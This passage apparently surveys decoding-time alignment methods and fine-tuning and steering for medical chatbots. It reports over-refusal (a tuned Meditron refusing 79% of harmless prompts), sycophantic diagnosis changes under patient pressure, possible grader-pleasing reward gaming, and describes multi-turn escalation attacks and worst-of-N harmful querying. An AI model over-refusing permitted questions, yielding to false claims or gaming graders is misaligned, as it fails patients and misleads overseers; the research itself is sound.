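Best-of-N wastes computation by finishing answers that started badly. CARDS, the method of Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, checks an answer one segment at a time:

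1. The base model writes until its entropy rises above a threshold, which often marks the start of a new idea, or until the segment reaches a length limit such as 32 tokens.
2. The reward model scores the whole text so far.
3. The system keeps the segment with probability exp((r − τ)/β), capped at 1, where r is the score and τ a target that rises as the answer grows.
4. If it rejects the segment, the base model rewrites only that segment.

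A segment that scores above the target always stays. At β = 0.5, a segment that scores one point below the target stays 14% of the time. Cutting the text at natural breaks helps because the reward model scored complete thoughts more accurately than fixed-length pieces.

The table shows the cost of 128-token answers from an early 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Base-model passes per answer | Reward-model passes per answer | Minutes per 100 answers |
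|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96.2 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |

CARDS took 68% less time than best-of-20 here and 80% less with a Mistral model. GPT-4 also rated its answers slightly higher than those from best-of-20 and a PPO-trained model. However, CARDS still used almost seven times as many passes as a single ordinary answer. In the break-even example, cutting the total cost of best-of-20 by 68% would raise the break-even point from 45,000 answers to about 156,000. Segments end at different places in different answers, which makes it hard to process many requests together, as a busy service has to.

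The blockwise search used in controlled decoding draws the same number of candidates for every block. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) draw more candidates for early blocks and fewer for later ones. With 12 candidates for four blocks, they might draw 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 for each.

At the same budget as best-of-30, this schedule raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against ordinary sampling from 69% to 78% on helpful and harmless dialogue, with GPT-4.1 as judge. On grade-school mathematics it raised Mistral 7B's win rate from 54% to 77%, but slightly lowered that of the weaker Pythia model. An operator could presumably use a smaller budget instead and keep the old quality. Allocating more of the budget to later blocks gave worse results in these tests. Quamar and colleagues acknowledge that the best schedule depends on the task, and a medical answer that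 ends with its most important warning might need a different one.

### Letting a small model write the draft

Speculative sampling speeds up a large model by having a small "draft" model propose several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. The large model accepts each token with probability

min(1, large model's probability / draft model's probability)

The correction after each rejection makes the final text follow the large model's distribution, which removes any preference the draft model has learned. Preference tuning the draft model also slows generation, because the two models disagree more often. For one pair of models, it cut the acceptance rate from 33% to 8%.

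Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, change the denominator to the draft model's probability before preference tuning. The tuned draft model proposes a token, and the large model checks it against the untuned one. Multiplying the two steps gives

large model's probability × tuned probability / untuned probability

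which is the product that emulated fine-tuning uses. No reward model has to run during generation.

Their proof that this recovers the RLHF optimum leaves out normalising constants, so the match is only approximate. With the probabilities from the earlier emulated fine-tuning example, the procedure assigns 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 to "Most", "While" and "Have", whereas the properly normalised product assigns them 0.36, 0.36 and 0.29.

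The table shows the time per answer and, in brackets, the average score from a separate reward model.

| Large model | One ordinary answer | Best-of-N | Shifted draft model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5 s (5.63) | 58.0 s (6.37), N = 10 | 10.7 s (6.14) |
| OPT-6.7B | 5.5 s (3.21) | 22.7 s (3.28), N = 5 | 7.8 s (3.88) |
| OPT-13B | 9.5 s (3.13) | 69.4 s (3.49), N = 5 | 13.6 s (4.06) |

The method was 2.9 to 5.4 times faster than best-of-N. It scored higher than best-of-N on the two older OPT models but lower on Llama, the strongest of the three. Best-of-10 took almost nine times as long as generating one answer, so its samples gained little from running in parallel. A server better equipped to run them in parallel would narrow the gap in speed. The draft models had at most half a billion parameters, so training them with DPO takes little compute, but their small size may limit how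 well their preferences carry over to new subjects.

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, keep the reward model and let the draft model write whole reasoning steps. Several candidates for the next step each get the score

r(x,y) + β log(π_ref(y|x)/π_small(y|x))

where π_small is the draft model. The second term corrects for the fact that the draft model wrote the candidates, so choosing among them approximates the large model's tilted distribution. If the chosen step scores below a threshold, the large model writes new candidates itself. This happened for 8% to 23% of steps.

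With 16 candidates, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 1.7-billion-parameter draft model, the system produced 51% more steps per second than the large model alone using the same kind of selection, and its accuracy was 3% lower in relative terms. Total delay fell by up to 28%. The reduction would have been larger, but the answers contained more steps. All the tests were on mathematics and science questions.

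### Training a model to imitate its own best answers

An operator can also do the extra computation for best-of-N once, during training, and then generate only one answer per prompt. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to match the distribution of its own best-of-N answers. The loss combines the KL divergence in both directions. One direction penalises the model for missing answers that best-of-N would return, and the other penalises it for giving answers that best-of-N would not return.

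This is RLHF with a particular reward. Let C(y) be the share of the base model's answers to the same prompt that score lower than y. If no answers tie, the best-of-N distribution is

π_N(y|x) = N · π_ref(y|x) · C(y)^(N−1)

C(y)^(N−1) equals exp((N−1) · log C(y)), so this is a tilted distribution with reward log C(y) and β = 1/(N−1). Like best-of-N, this reward depends only on the order of the scores.

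In the break-even example, drawing and scoring 16 answers to each of 20,000 training prompts would take about 187 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning would add to that. Each later answer would again take 2 GPU-seconds. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of this training at most matches best-of-N from the original model. Sessa and colleagues ran repeated rounds, updating the reference model along with the trained one, and tested the method on summarisation and on Google's Gemma models.

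### Training a model that will be used with best-of-N

Some developers plan to keep using best-of-N after training. Ordinary RLHF is the wrong way to train their models because it optimizes the average quality of a model's answers, while best-of-N uses only the best of several.

Suppose one trained model always gives the headache answer B, with a reward of 1. Another gives the best answer, C, 30% of the time and the worst, A, 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.6. The first model is better when each model answers once. With best-of-4, the first model's reward is still 1, while the second model's four answers include C 76% of the time, which raises its average reward to 1.52. A developer who plans to use best-of-4 but compares the models on single answers would therefore choose the worse one.

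Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, therefore optimise the win rate after selection. They compare best-of-N from the trained model with best-of-N from the base model, and keep the usual KL penalty. They prove that for any test-time procedure there is some transformed reward for which ordinary RLHF gives the optimal model. Finding it exactly is impractical for a real language model, so they approximate it in three steps:

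1. Draw 100 answers to each training prompt from the base model, and replace each reward with C(y), the share of those answers that y beats (a tie counts as half).
2. Transform this share to suit the test-time procedure. For best-of-4 they use exp(10·C).
3. Run PPO with the transformed reward.

The exponential gives more weight to improvements near the top. Moving from the 90th percentile to the 100th raises the transformed reward about 55 times as much as moving from the 50th to the 60th. The trained model can therefore give some mediocre answers and still score well if it also gives more excellent ones.

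An attacker may ask the same harmful question many times and keep the worst reply. For safety, Balashankar and colleagues therefore reverse the transformation and use −exp(−10·C), which penalises the lowest-ranked answers most.

With Google's PaLM-2 S, the method improved on the best existing training method by up to 3% in best-of-4 win rate for helpfulness and up to 8% for summarisation. Against an attacker who keeps the worst of four answers, the gain for harmlessness was up to 5%. A larger model judged the answers, and its verdicts matched human preferences about 77% of the time. The first step alone, using the share C(y) as the reward, also improved the balance between win rate and KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness when the trained model gave only one answer.

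These gains still require all the computation of best-of-N. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar advantage in mathematics. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B on its own best-of-16 answers improved its best-of-N accuracy, but training it directly for best-of-N improved it more. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) extends this direct training to other test-time strategies, including majority voting.

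### What leading laboratories do

The largest developers train safety into their models and add further protection at deployment. In a September 2026 account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI says it defends against cyber abuse with refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and offline detection of misuse. For the earlier GPT-5.6, the company had added classifiers that read activations. OpenAI credits new training techniques with making Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions.

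Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two forms of one model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that prevent certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. With the earlier Fable 5, some requests were sent to another model, Opus 4.8, rather than refused outright. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions had no such fallback.

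A separate safeguard is also easier to correct. When Fable 5's biology classifier blocked too many harmless requests, Anthropic rewrote its rules with outside experts and retrained it. The company reports that the new version triggers on far fewer harmless requests and still generally catches harmful ones. Where the classifier draws the line could matter to patients, since an ordinary question about an infection may resemble a dangerous one.

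These safeguards decide whether to send an answer, or which model writes it. They don't search for a better answer, so they can use much less compute than best-of-N. If a classifier took as long as one reward-model score in the break-even example, it would add 0.1 GPU-seconds, or 5%, to each answer. Developers also give their chat applications a system prompt, which takes little effort to change and needs no training.

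### What a customer of a closed model can use

A customer who sees only a model's text output can use selection, prompting and revision, or add a separate classifier or a corrector such as Aligner. They can also use blockwise search, but only if the interface lets them supply the start of an answer for the model to continue.

Sparse steering and both speculative methods need the large model's token probabilities, and CARDS needs that model's entropy at each step. A provider could run these methods, but a customer who receives only text cannot. The same is true of BOND and InfAlign, unless the provider sells suitable fine-tuning as a service.

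Customers also pay by the token. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer cost 3.5 cents. Best-of-16 would cost 56 cents if the provider charged for the prompt every time, or about $30,000 more over 57,000 answers. Adding 1,000 tokens of instructions to the system prompt would cost $570 more over the same number of answers.

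## What has fine-tuning achieved in medical dialogue?

Fine-tuning has taught open models to ask better questions in simulated consultations and to refuse harmful medical requests more often. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated patients, AI judges or both. One of the largest safety gains came with a sharp rise in refusals of harmless questions, and medical tuning can also leave a model less safe than the general model it started from.

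### What a medical assistant has to do

The person with the three-day headache has left out facts needed to judge whether it is dangerous, such as whether the pain came on suddenly, so a good assistant asks about them. If the pain was sudden and severe, the assistant should stop asking questions and send the person to emergency care. If several causes remain possible after the person answers, it should say so and not pick one. The person may then insist, wrongly, that a headache can't be serious if painkillers help, and the assistant must not give in. Later they may ask how to get a controlled drug without a prescription. The assistant should refuse, but still answer an ordinary question about the dose of a painkiller.

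These demands conflict. An assistant that asks too many questions delays the emergency referral, and one that has learned to refuse readily may decline to answer the question about the dose. Mistakes also affect later turns. If the assistant never asks how the pain began, its later responses are all based on incomplete information. Medical exam questions test little of this, because they supply the relevant facts in advance.

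### Scoring answers with physicians' criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test of these skills. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and assigned each criterion positive or negative points. A grading model decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

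For the headache, the criteria might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the pain began suddenly | +8 |
| Explains when to seek emergency care | +7 |
| Uses plain language | +5 |
| Recommends an unsafe dose of a painkiller | −7 |

If answer B explains the warning signs in plain language but asks no questions, it earns 12 of 20 points, or 60%. A reply that did everything else right but recommended an unsafe dose would earn 13, or 65%. Adding up points this way lets thoroughness offset dangerous advice.

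HealthBench groups its conversations into seven themes, which include emergency referrals, context seeking (asking for missing facts) and hedging (expressing the right amount of uncertainty). In *DOCTOR-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured average scores of 46.4 out of 100 for GPT-5, 31.2 for GPT-4.1 and 25.1 for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the scores are a 2025 baseline and a poor guide to the best chatbots now.

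### Learning from simulated consultations

Because HealthBench fixes the earlier turns, a model can do well on it without ever having run a consultation. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on consultations of its own, and called the result Doctor-R1. The training has four steps:

1. Another language model plays a patient with a particular illness and answers the doctor model's questions.
2. After each turn, an AI evaluator scores the doctor model's reply on eight qualities, including safety, accuracy, information gathering and empathy.
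3. When the consultation ends, the doctor model gets a further reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one.
4. GRPO updates the weights using these rewards.

The reward for a turn is normally a weighted sum of the eight scores. An unsafe reply gets −1 regardless of its other scores, and a reply with a serious failure of reasoning or accuracy gets −0.75.

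The table gives HealthBench scores for the base model and three ways of training it.

| | Overall | Emergency referrals | Context seeking | Hedging | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1 | 45.4 | 16.4 | 25.3 | 28.0 |
| After SFT | 29.5 | 49.7 | 22.8 | 29.1 | 32.5 |
| With PPO | 33.2 | 51.8 | 23.8 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| With GRPO | 36.3 | 54.4 | 26.4 | 33.7 | 47.2 |

Training improved every theme, and reinforcement learning improved on SFT. Simulated consultations should be best at teaching a model to ask for missing facts, but this remained the weakest theme, and most of its improvement came from SFT alone. Gains on a second benchmark, MAQuE, were similarly uneven. Doctor-R1's empathy score rose from 43 to 94 and its diagnostic accuracy from 49% to 60%, but its coverage of the relevant information rose only from 33.5% to 38.5%. The evaluator rewards empathy directly, and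 a warmer tone is probably easier to learn than better questioning.

The gap between PPO and GRPO is less certain than it looks. Doctor-R1 also keeps a store of its most successful exchanges and adds similar ones to the prompt as advice. Without this store, the GRPO version scored 31.7. The PPO version's scores for communication and context awareness are identical to those of a version with a simpler way of searching the store, so the two algorithms may not have had the same help from it. Lai and colleagues also report that Doctor-R1 beat Grok-4 and Baichuan-M2, a medical model four times its size. But the overall average reported for each of those models is higher than all seven of its theme scores, which is impossible, so these comparisons are unreliable.

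### Making safety a veto

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, turn physicians' standards into a reward that a thorough but dangerous answer cannot exploit. For each medical question, a language model writes criteria of three kinds, and physicians correct samples of its work. S₁ is the weighted share of the essential criteria that an answer meets, S₂ counts extras such as empathy, and S₃ counts safety violations. The reward is

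min(S₁ + α·S₂, 1 + b) − λ·S₃

where α sets the value of each extra and b limits how much the extras can add. The penalty λ is at least 1 + b, so a single violation brings the reward to zero or below. With α = 0.1, b = 0.2 and λ = 1.2, a perfect answer with two extras gets 1.2, and falls to 0 if it also recommends an unsafe dose. Answer B, with 60% of the essential criteria and no extras, gets 0.6. The safe but incomplete answer now wins, the reverse of its ranking when points simply add up.

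Geng and colleagues trained a reward model to judge answers one criterion at a time, then used it to train Qwen3-8B. They held the reward signal constant and compared three algorithms:

| Algorithm | Safety | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.10% | 72.05% |
| PPO | 87.40% | 74.20% |
| GRPO | 90.26% | 76.39% |

The two algorithms that both studies tested rank in the same order here as in the Doctor-R1 study. However, DPO learned from fixed pairs of answers written by other models, while PPO and GRPO learned from new answers that the model generated during training. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data. When GRPO received all the criteria as one blended score, safety fell to 81.50% and overall accuracy to 73.15%, below PPO. On these figures, reward design mattered more than the choice between PPO and GRPO.

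It is unclear what "accuracy" measures here. The three component scores in the GRPO row match, to two decimal places, those that Geng and colleagues report elsewhere for their reward model. The headline gain of 22.3 points over Qwen3-8B also equals the reward model's advantage at judging which of two answers is better. Some of the numbers may therefore describe how well a model grades medical answers rather than how well it writes them. The benchmark also consists of individual questions, so it does not test how well a model handles a consultation.

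### Training on whole consultations

A model can guess the right diagnosis even after asking the patient poor questions. *MedDDC-Eval* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates questioning separately from diagnosis. Each model questions a simulated patient, and the same outside model then makes a diagnosis from each transcript. Replacing each model's own diagnosis with the outside model's reversed the ranking for 18% of pairs of models on cases from hospital records and 36% on cases from online consultations. A benchmark that scores only the models' own diagnoses can thus misrank how well they question patients.

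Half of the score is for the diagnosis, 40% for covering the questions that medical annotators considered most important, and 10% for asking them early. The first two parts use the F1 score, which penalises both omissions and unnecessary items. If a case has eight important questions and the model asks ten, five of which match, its F1 score is 2·5/(8 + 10), or 56%.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on 912 cases. The model conducted eight consultations of up to seven turns for each starting prompt and received one reward for each consultation as a whole. They tested it on 170 other cases.

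| | Diagnosis | Important questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, before training | 33.1 | 48.1 | 43.8 |
| Hospital records, after training | 44.6 | 57.2 | 53.4 |
| Online consultations, before training | 39.8 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
| Online consultations, after training | 41.8 | 52.6 | 50.2 |

This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can improve how a model conducts a consultation, because the same outside model made the diagnoses before and after training. The trained model also had a higher total than GPT-5.4, which scored 49.7 and 46.6. But the training cases came from hospital records. On the online consultations, the model asked more of the important questions, yet the diagnosis score rose by only 2 points. The experiment covers one training run, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between runs.

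Both parts of the reward improved the total score. It fell by 4.9 points on hospital records and 3.6 on online consultations without the reward for diagnosis, and by 4.1 and 4.2 without the reward for important questions. Doctor-R1 scored 39.3 and 43.1 on the same test, below Qwen3-32B without further training. Doctor-R1's training may still have helped, since the model has a quarter as many parameters as Qwen3-32B and the test did not include its base model.

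### Teaching a model what to refuse

Safety studies mostly use single requests. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) used CARES-18K, a set of synthetic medical prompts divided almost evenly into harmless, mildly harmful, moderately harmful and severely harmful. They trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for up to five rounds. In each round, the model answers the prompts, a judge labels each answer as accepting, cautious or refusing, and the model trains on those labels with KTO and then DPO. The version that does better on a validation set goes into the next round.

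Meditron-8B, a version of Llama with extra training on medical text, had the largest gain in safety. After one round of DPO, its safety score rose from 0.57 to 0.81, but the share of harmless prompts that it refused or answered with unneeded caution also rose, from 17% to 79%.

The safety score doesn't show how bad this trade is. Three quarters of the prompts are harmful, so a model that refused every prompt would score about 0.75, well above all four models before training. Nghiem and colleagues also use a combined measure, weighted 60% on the safety score and 40% on answering harmless prompts normally. On that measure, the Meditron version with the 42% gain did worse than the original, scoring 0.57 compared with 0.67.

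The other models changed less. DPO raised the safety score from 0.63 to 0.71 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.56 to 0.60 for Mistral-7B, but Mistral's wrongful refusals also rose, from 17% to 23%. Over several rounds, KTO usually did better than DPO, and most of the improvement came in the early rounds.

The results depended heavily on the judge, so a hospital that used this method would in effect set its refusal policy by choosing one. The larger Llama was too cautious when it judged its own answers to harmless prompts, and training on those judgements made it refuse more harmless prompts. For Meditron and Mistral, using an untuned 3-billion-parameter Llama as an outside judge led to fewer wrongful refusals but lower safety scores than using a version tuned to imitate GPT-4o-mini.

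In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) relied more on examples. They trained Qwen3-32B with supervised fine-tuning on more than 300,000 exam-style questions with worked reasoning, which 160 physicians had helped to check, together with material on medical ethics and safety. They then applied GRPO on about 10,000 red-teaming queries, which are written to provoke unsafe answers.

| | Qwen3-32B | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
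|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafety (higher is better) | 65.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| MedEthics (higher is better) | 64.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| MedSafetyBench harm score (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.10 |

SFT brought most of the improvement on all three tests. The MedSafety and MedEthics percentages are consistent with 150 questions per test. If so, GRPO added four correct answers on MedSafety and one on MedEthics. GRPO's contribution is clearer on MedSafetyBench, where three AI judges rate replies to harmful requests. None of these results shows how often SafeMed-R1 refuses harmless questions, so it could have the same problem as Meditron.

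SafeMed-R1 did well with human judges on a narrower task. Two senior clinicians and a pharmacist judged written answers to 30 medication cases from the model and five junior doctors, without knowing who wrote them. They found no significant difference in correctness, but rated the model higher on medication safety and usefulness. The model received each case in full, so it did not have to find out what the patient was taking.

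Jin, Ying and colleagues (2026) also reduced risky answers with SFT alone in *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on answers that a much larger DeepSeek model had written and an AI evaluator had approved. The share of risky answers fell from 16.2% to 4.9% after one round and 3.2% after five, close to the larger model's 3.4%. Here too, the model was tested on single questions.

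### Does medical tuning make models less safe?

The main evidence against medical tuning comes from *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Japanese conversations. Liu and colleagues started from 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association and had language models write requests that violate them. Largely the same models then turned these requests into conversations that begin innocently and move towards the harmful request. They tested 22 models on 2,345 three-turn conversations, and two AI judges scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

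The median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. The conversations are designed to escalate, usually from a harmless first message to a harmful last one, so some of this fall would appear even if each model treated every message separately. Measuring the effect of the conversation itself would also require giving the same models the final request on its own.

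The differences between models are more informative, because every model faced the same messages. Claude Opus 4.1 scored above 9 throughout, and GPT-5 scored between 8 and 9. Most of the commercial models avoided very harmful replies (a score of 2 or below) in more than 85% of conversations. The six medical models did so in only 14% to 36% of the Japanese conversations. They did even worse in comparable English ones, at 8% to 16%, so unfamiliarity with Japanese does not explain their weakness.

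That gap alone doesn't show that medical tuning is to blame. The commercial models had extensive safety training and may also have had filters around them, while the medical models were open and often small. Within each family of models, larger ones were safer. The fairest comparison is between a medical model and the general model it came from:

| General model | Score | Medical version | Score |
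|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.60 | II-Medical-8B | 4.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.40 | II-Medical-32B | 4.85 |

The models in each pair have the same size and starting point, so the further training probably caused the loss. Nghiem and colleagues' results also support this, since Meditron's initial safety score was 0.57 and the Llama model it came from scored 0.63. The evidence is still limited, with two pairs from one developer and a small difference in a third pair.

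Even in these pairs, the medical content may not have caused the loss of safety, since other harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals too. None of these studies compared medical tuning with an equal amount of non-medical tuning. SafeMed-R1, which started from Qwen3-32B as II-Medical-32B did, became safer on its own tests after training that included safety and ethics data. Ding and colleagues' results for other medical models are mixed too. On MedSafetyBench, Baichuan-M2 had a lower harm score than the general Qwen3-32B (1.15 against 1.33), while HuatuoGPT-o1-70B had a higher one (1.58). The most likely explanation is that developers of some medical models trained for medical knowledge and did too little to preserve the refusals the base model had already learned, which would make the loss avoidable.

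### Simulated patients and AI judges

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of consultations, and no hospital could let a partly trained model conduct them with real patients, so researchers use simulated patients instead. These are easier to interview than real ones. In MedDDC-Eval, the patient model answers from a fixed list of facts about the case, whereas a real patient may forget when the pain began, play down a symptom out of embarrassment or stop replying. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator does not capture this variety. The same simulator also played the patient in training and testing, so the model may have learned to question that simulator in particular.

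Resisting a patient's false beliefs is the least tested demand on a medical assistant. None of these studies separately scores whether the model keeps a correct answer when a patient disagrees. Training with a cooperative simulated patient gives the model little practice at this, and rewarding empathy might even encourage it to give in.

AI judges cause a different problem when they favor the same qualities as the training reward. Doctor-R1's evaluator scores accuracy, completeness and communication, and HealthBench's grading model also scores these, among other qualities. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning to write in a way that AI graders score highly. Lai and colleagues also had two physicians rate the model, who placed it roughly level with GPT-5 and Baichuan-M2, but that is a very small panel.

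Where researchers have checked AI judges against people, the two agree well enough to detect large differences. On 327 replies from the Japanese benchmark, the judges' scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 and differed from them by 1.5 points on average. Random errors of that size largely cancel out over thousands of replies, but a shared bias would remain. Such a bias could matter for a difference as small as the 1.1-point drop from Qwen3-8B to its medical version.

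Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025) did test their chatbot in conversation with people. *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* describes NoteAid-Chatbot, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that explains hospital discharge notes. They trained it with SFT on synthetic conversations and then with PPO, rewarding it according to a simulated patient's score on a comprehension test afterwards. This reward measures a result of the conversation instead of a judge's opinion of it, but the simulated patient was GPT-4o-mini, which has far more medical knowledge than most patients.

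In the human test, the chatbot, an expert or a non-expert taught each participant about a discharge note for 15 minutes, and the participant then took a comprehension test. Jang and colleagues report that the chatbot taught better than the non-experts. But the participants were playing patients with someone else's discharge note, and the chatbot was given the full note. It did not have to diagnose anyone or decide whether they needed an ambulance.

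## What have test-time methods achieved in medical dialogue?

Steering can make a small medical model keep a correct answer when a user insists on a false one, and systems that check or rewrite answers score better on safety benchmarks. Most of this evidence comes from single questions or facts the model could look up in a patient's record, and AI models did most of the grading. No one appears to have published a trial of best-of-N or reward-guided decoding in multi-turn conversations with patients.

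### How often models give in to patients

The fine-tuning studies hardly tested whether a model keeps a correct diagnosis when a patient disagrees. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured this in nine models. Each model read 1,391 cases, rewritten as patients describing their own symptoms, and listed the five most likely diagnoses for each. A simulated patient then insisted for three turns that they had a particular condition, without adding any medical information.

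The patient's false belief ranged from a plausible wrong diagnosis to an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome". On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2% of conversations and switched to a third diagnosis in another 19.5%. The table shows four of the models, and its accuracy columns cover only the exam-style cases, with a plausible wrong belief.

| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis (plausible wrong belief) | Adopted an invented disease | Correct before pressure | Correct after pressure |
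|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% | 60.3% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% | 43.4% | 31.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% | 46.4% | 29.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 40.2% | 8.1% |

When the patient said that something felt wrong but named no alternative, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations, more often than with most false beliefs. They changed it most often, in 86% of conversations, when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing. Some of these changes are ordinary drift, since GPT-5.6 Luna changed its diagnosis in 20% of conversations in which the patient asked only practical questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 8%.

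MedGemma and Gemma share a base model, so the gap between them suggests that medical tuning can make a model harder to sway, even though it seems to have weakened refusals in other models. However, this evidence comes from only one pair of models. The models also ran with their reasoning modes off, and the cases contained more clinical detail than most patients would give. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were the free versions of two popular chatbots, so they represent what many people use, but not the best models available.

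Making a model change its answer less often would not solve the problem, because patients are sometimes right. When the simulated patient named the correct diagnosis, the models moved from a wrong answer to the right one in 7% to 52% of conversations, depending on the model. When the patient's belief was wrong, the models made this correction in 0.9% of conversations. A good remedy would preserve the corrections that patients prompt and prevent harmful changes.

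### Steering only when the user applies pressure

*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) uses steering that switches on only when detectors find a problem in the user's latest message. It steers separately against sycophancy, which here means giving in to pressure, and hallucination, which here means accepting a claim that the patient's record does not support.

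They wrote 200 pairs of examples for each behaviour. Both examples in a pair contain the same record and question, but one ends with an answer that follows the record and the other with an answer that gives in. The team chose attention heads with probes, as in inference-time intervention, but kept only those whose removal reduced the behaviour. The steering direction v for each head is the difference between its average outputs on the two kinds of ending, scaled to length 1. While the model answers, the system replaces the head's output h with

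h + α · s · ρ(t) · σ · v

α is the steering strength, s is the detector's reading between 0 and 1, and σ is how much the head's output normally varies. The factor ρ(t) fades after the first few tokens, so the steering mainly affects the opening of the answer. With α = 6 and σ = 0.1, a reading of 0.82 moves the head's first output by 0.49, and a reading of 0.02 moves it by 0.012. To choose α, the team looked for the smallest value that changed the behaviour and left the text accurate and fluent.

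The main test used 200 reconstructed hospital discharge summaries. The model first answered a simple question, such as which hospital service was treating the patient. The user then contradicted it four times, beginning with a bare denial and ending with the claim that a named doctor had verified the wrong answer. Three versions of the test, for sycophancy, hallucination and both together, gave 600 sequences per model.

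| Effect of steering | MedGemma-1.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Held out longer | 551 | 487 |
| Gave way sooner | 12 | 48 |
| No difference | 37 | 65 |

Without steering, MedGemma gave way in 570 of the 600 sequences. "Held out longer" includes any delay, so a model that gave way at the fourth message instead of the first would count as a success.

A smaller test shows more clearly how well the steered models resisted pressure. It used ten records, three versions of each question and five levels of pressure. At the highest level, both unsteered models failed every time. The scores imply that steered MedGemma kept 29 of 30 answers correct and steered Gemma 26, compared with 24 for gpt-oss, an open model with 120 billion parameters. An unsteered 27-billion-parameter MedGemma kept one. Claude Sonnet 5 and o4-mini kept all 30 without steering, so steering is most useful to operators who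 need a small model they can run themselves.

Claude Sonnet 5 never gave way in Tripathi and colleagues' test, which asked about facts written in the record that the model could check again at every turn. But it changed nearly 30% of its diagnoses when the patient in Manoranjan and colleagues' test suggested a plausible alternative. Diagnosis is harder because it takes judgement, and a plausible alternative often has some evidence in its favour. The steering therefore succeeded on an easier version of the problem, and it is not known whether it would stop a model from changing its diagnosis when a patient suggests another.

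The experiment also lacks the most obvious baseline, a system prompt that tells the models not to abandon an answer that the record supports. The prompt used for both models told them only to be helpful and use the record. Adding the instruction would take only one more sentence, and prompting is the method that steering has most often failed to beat elsewhere.

### Side effects of the gates

The hallucination detector triggered steering on about 4% of ordinary questions and the sycophancy detector on about 2%. Answers produced with and without the system had an average similarity in meaning of 0.997 out of 1. Because the system left most answers alone, this average is a poor measure of how steering changed the few it did steer. An answer with one wrong dose could also score as very similar to the correct answer.

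The detectors also make errors. On new messages, MedGemma's pressure detector had an AUROC of 0.94, but its false-claim detector reached only 0.74. In Gemma, steering against one behaviour often affected the other. Tripathi and colleagues scored the separation between the two effects at 50 out of 100 for Gemma and 79 for MedGemma. Steering also did harm in four times as many sequences with Gemma as with MedGemma.

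To test whether steering makes a model refuse legitimate corrections, the team planted a wrong earlier answer in 100 conversations and had the user ask the model to check the record again. Gemma never explicitly denied what the record said, but MedGemma did so twice. This count includes only explicit denials, so it does not measure how often the models then gave the right answer.

MedGemma's false-claim detector averaged 0.993 on these legitimate requests, almost its maximum, so it evidently could not tell a justified correction from a false claim. The model could still recover because the right answer was in the record, but in practice the record may be wrong. A patient who says "I stopped taking that tablet last week" contradicts the record and is probably right. The example pairs train the steering to favour the record, and no one has tested it when the record is wrong. It could plausibly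 make the model reject a patient's true statement, since Buchan found that steering against sycophancy also made a general model less likely to agree with true statements.

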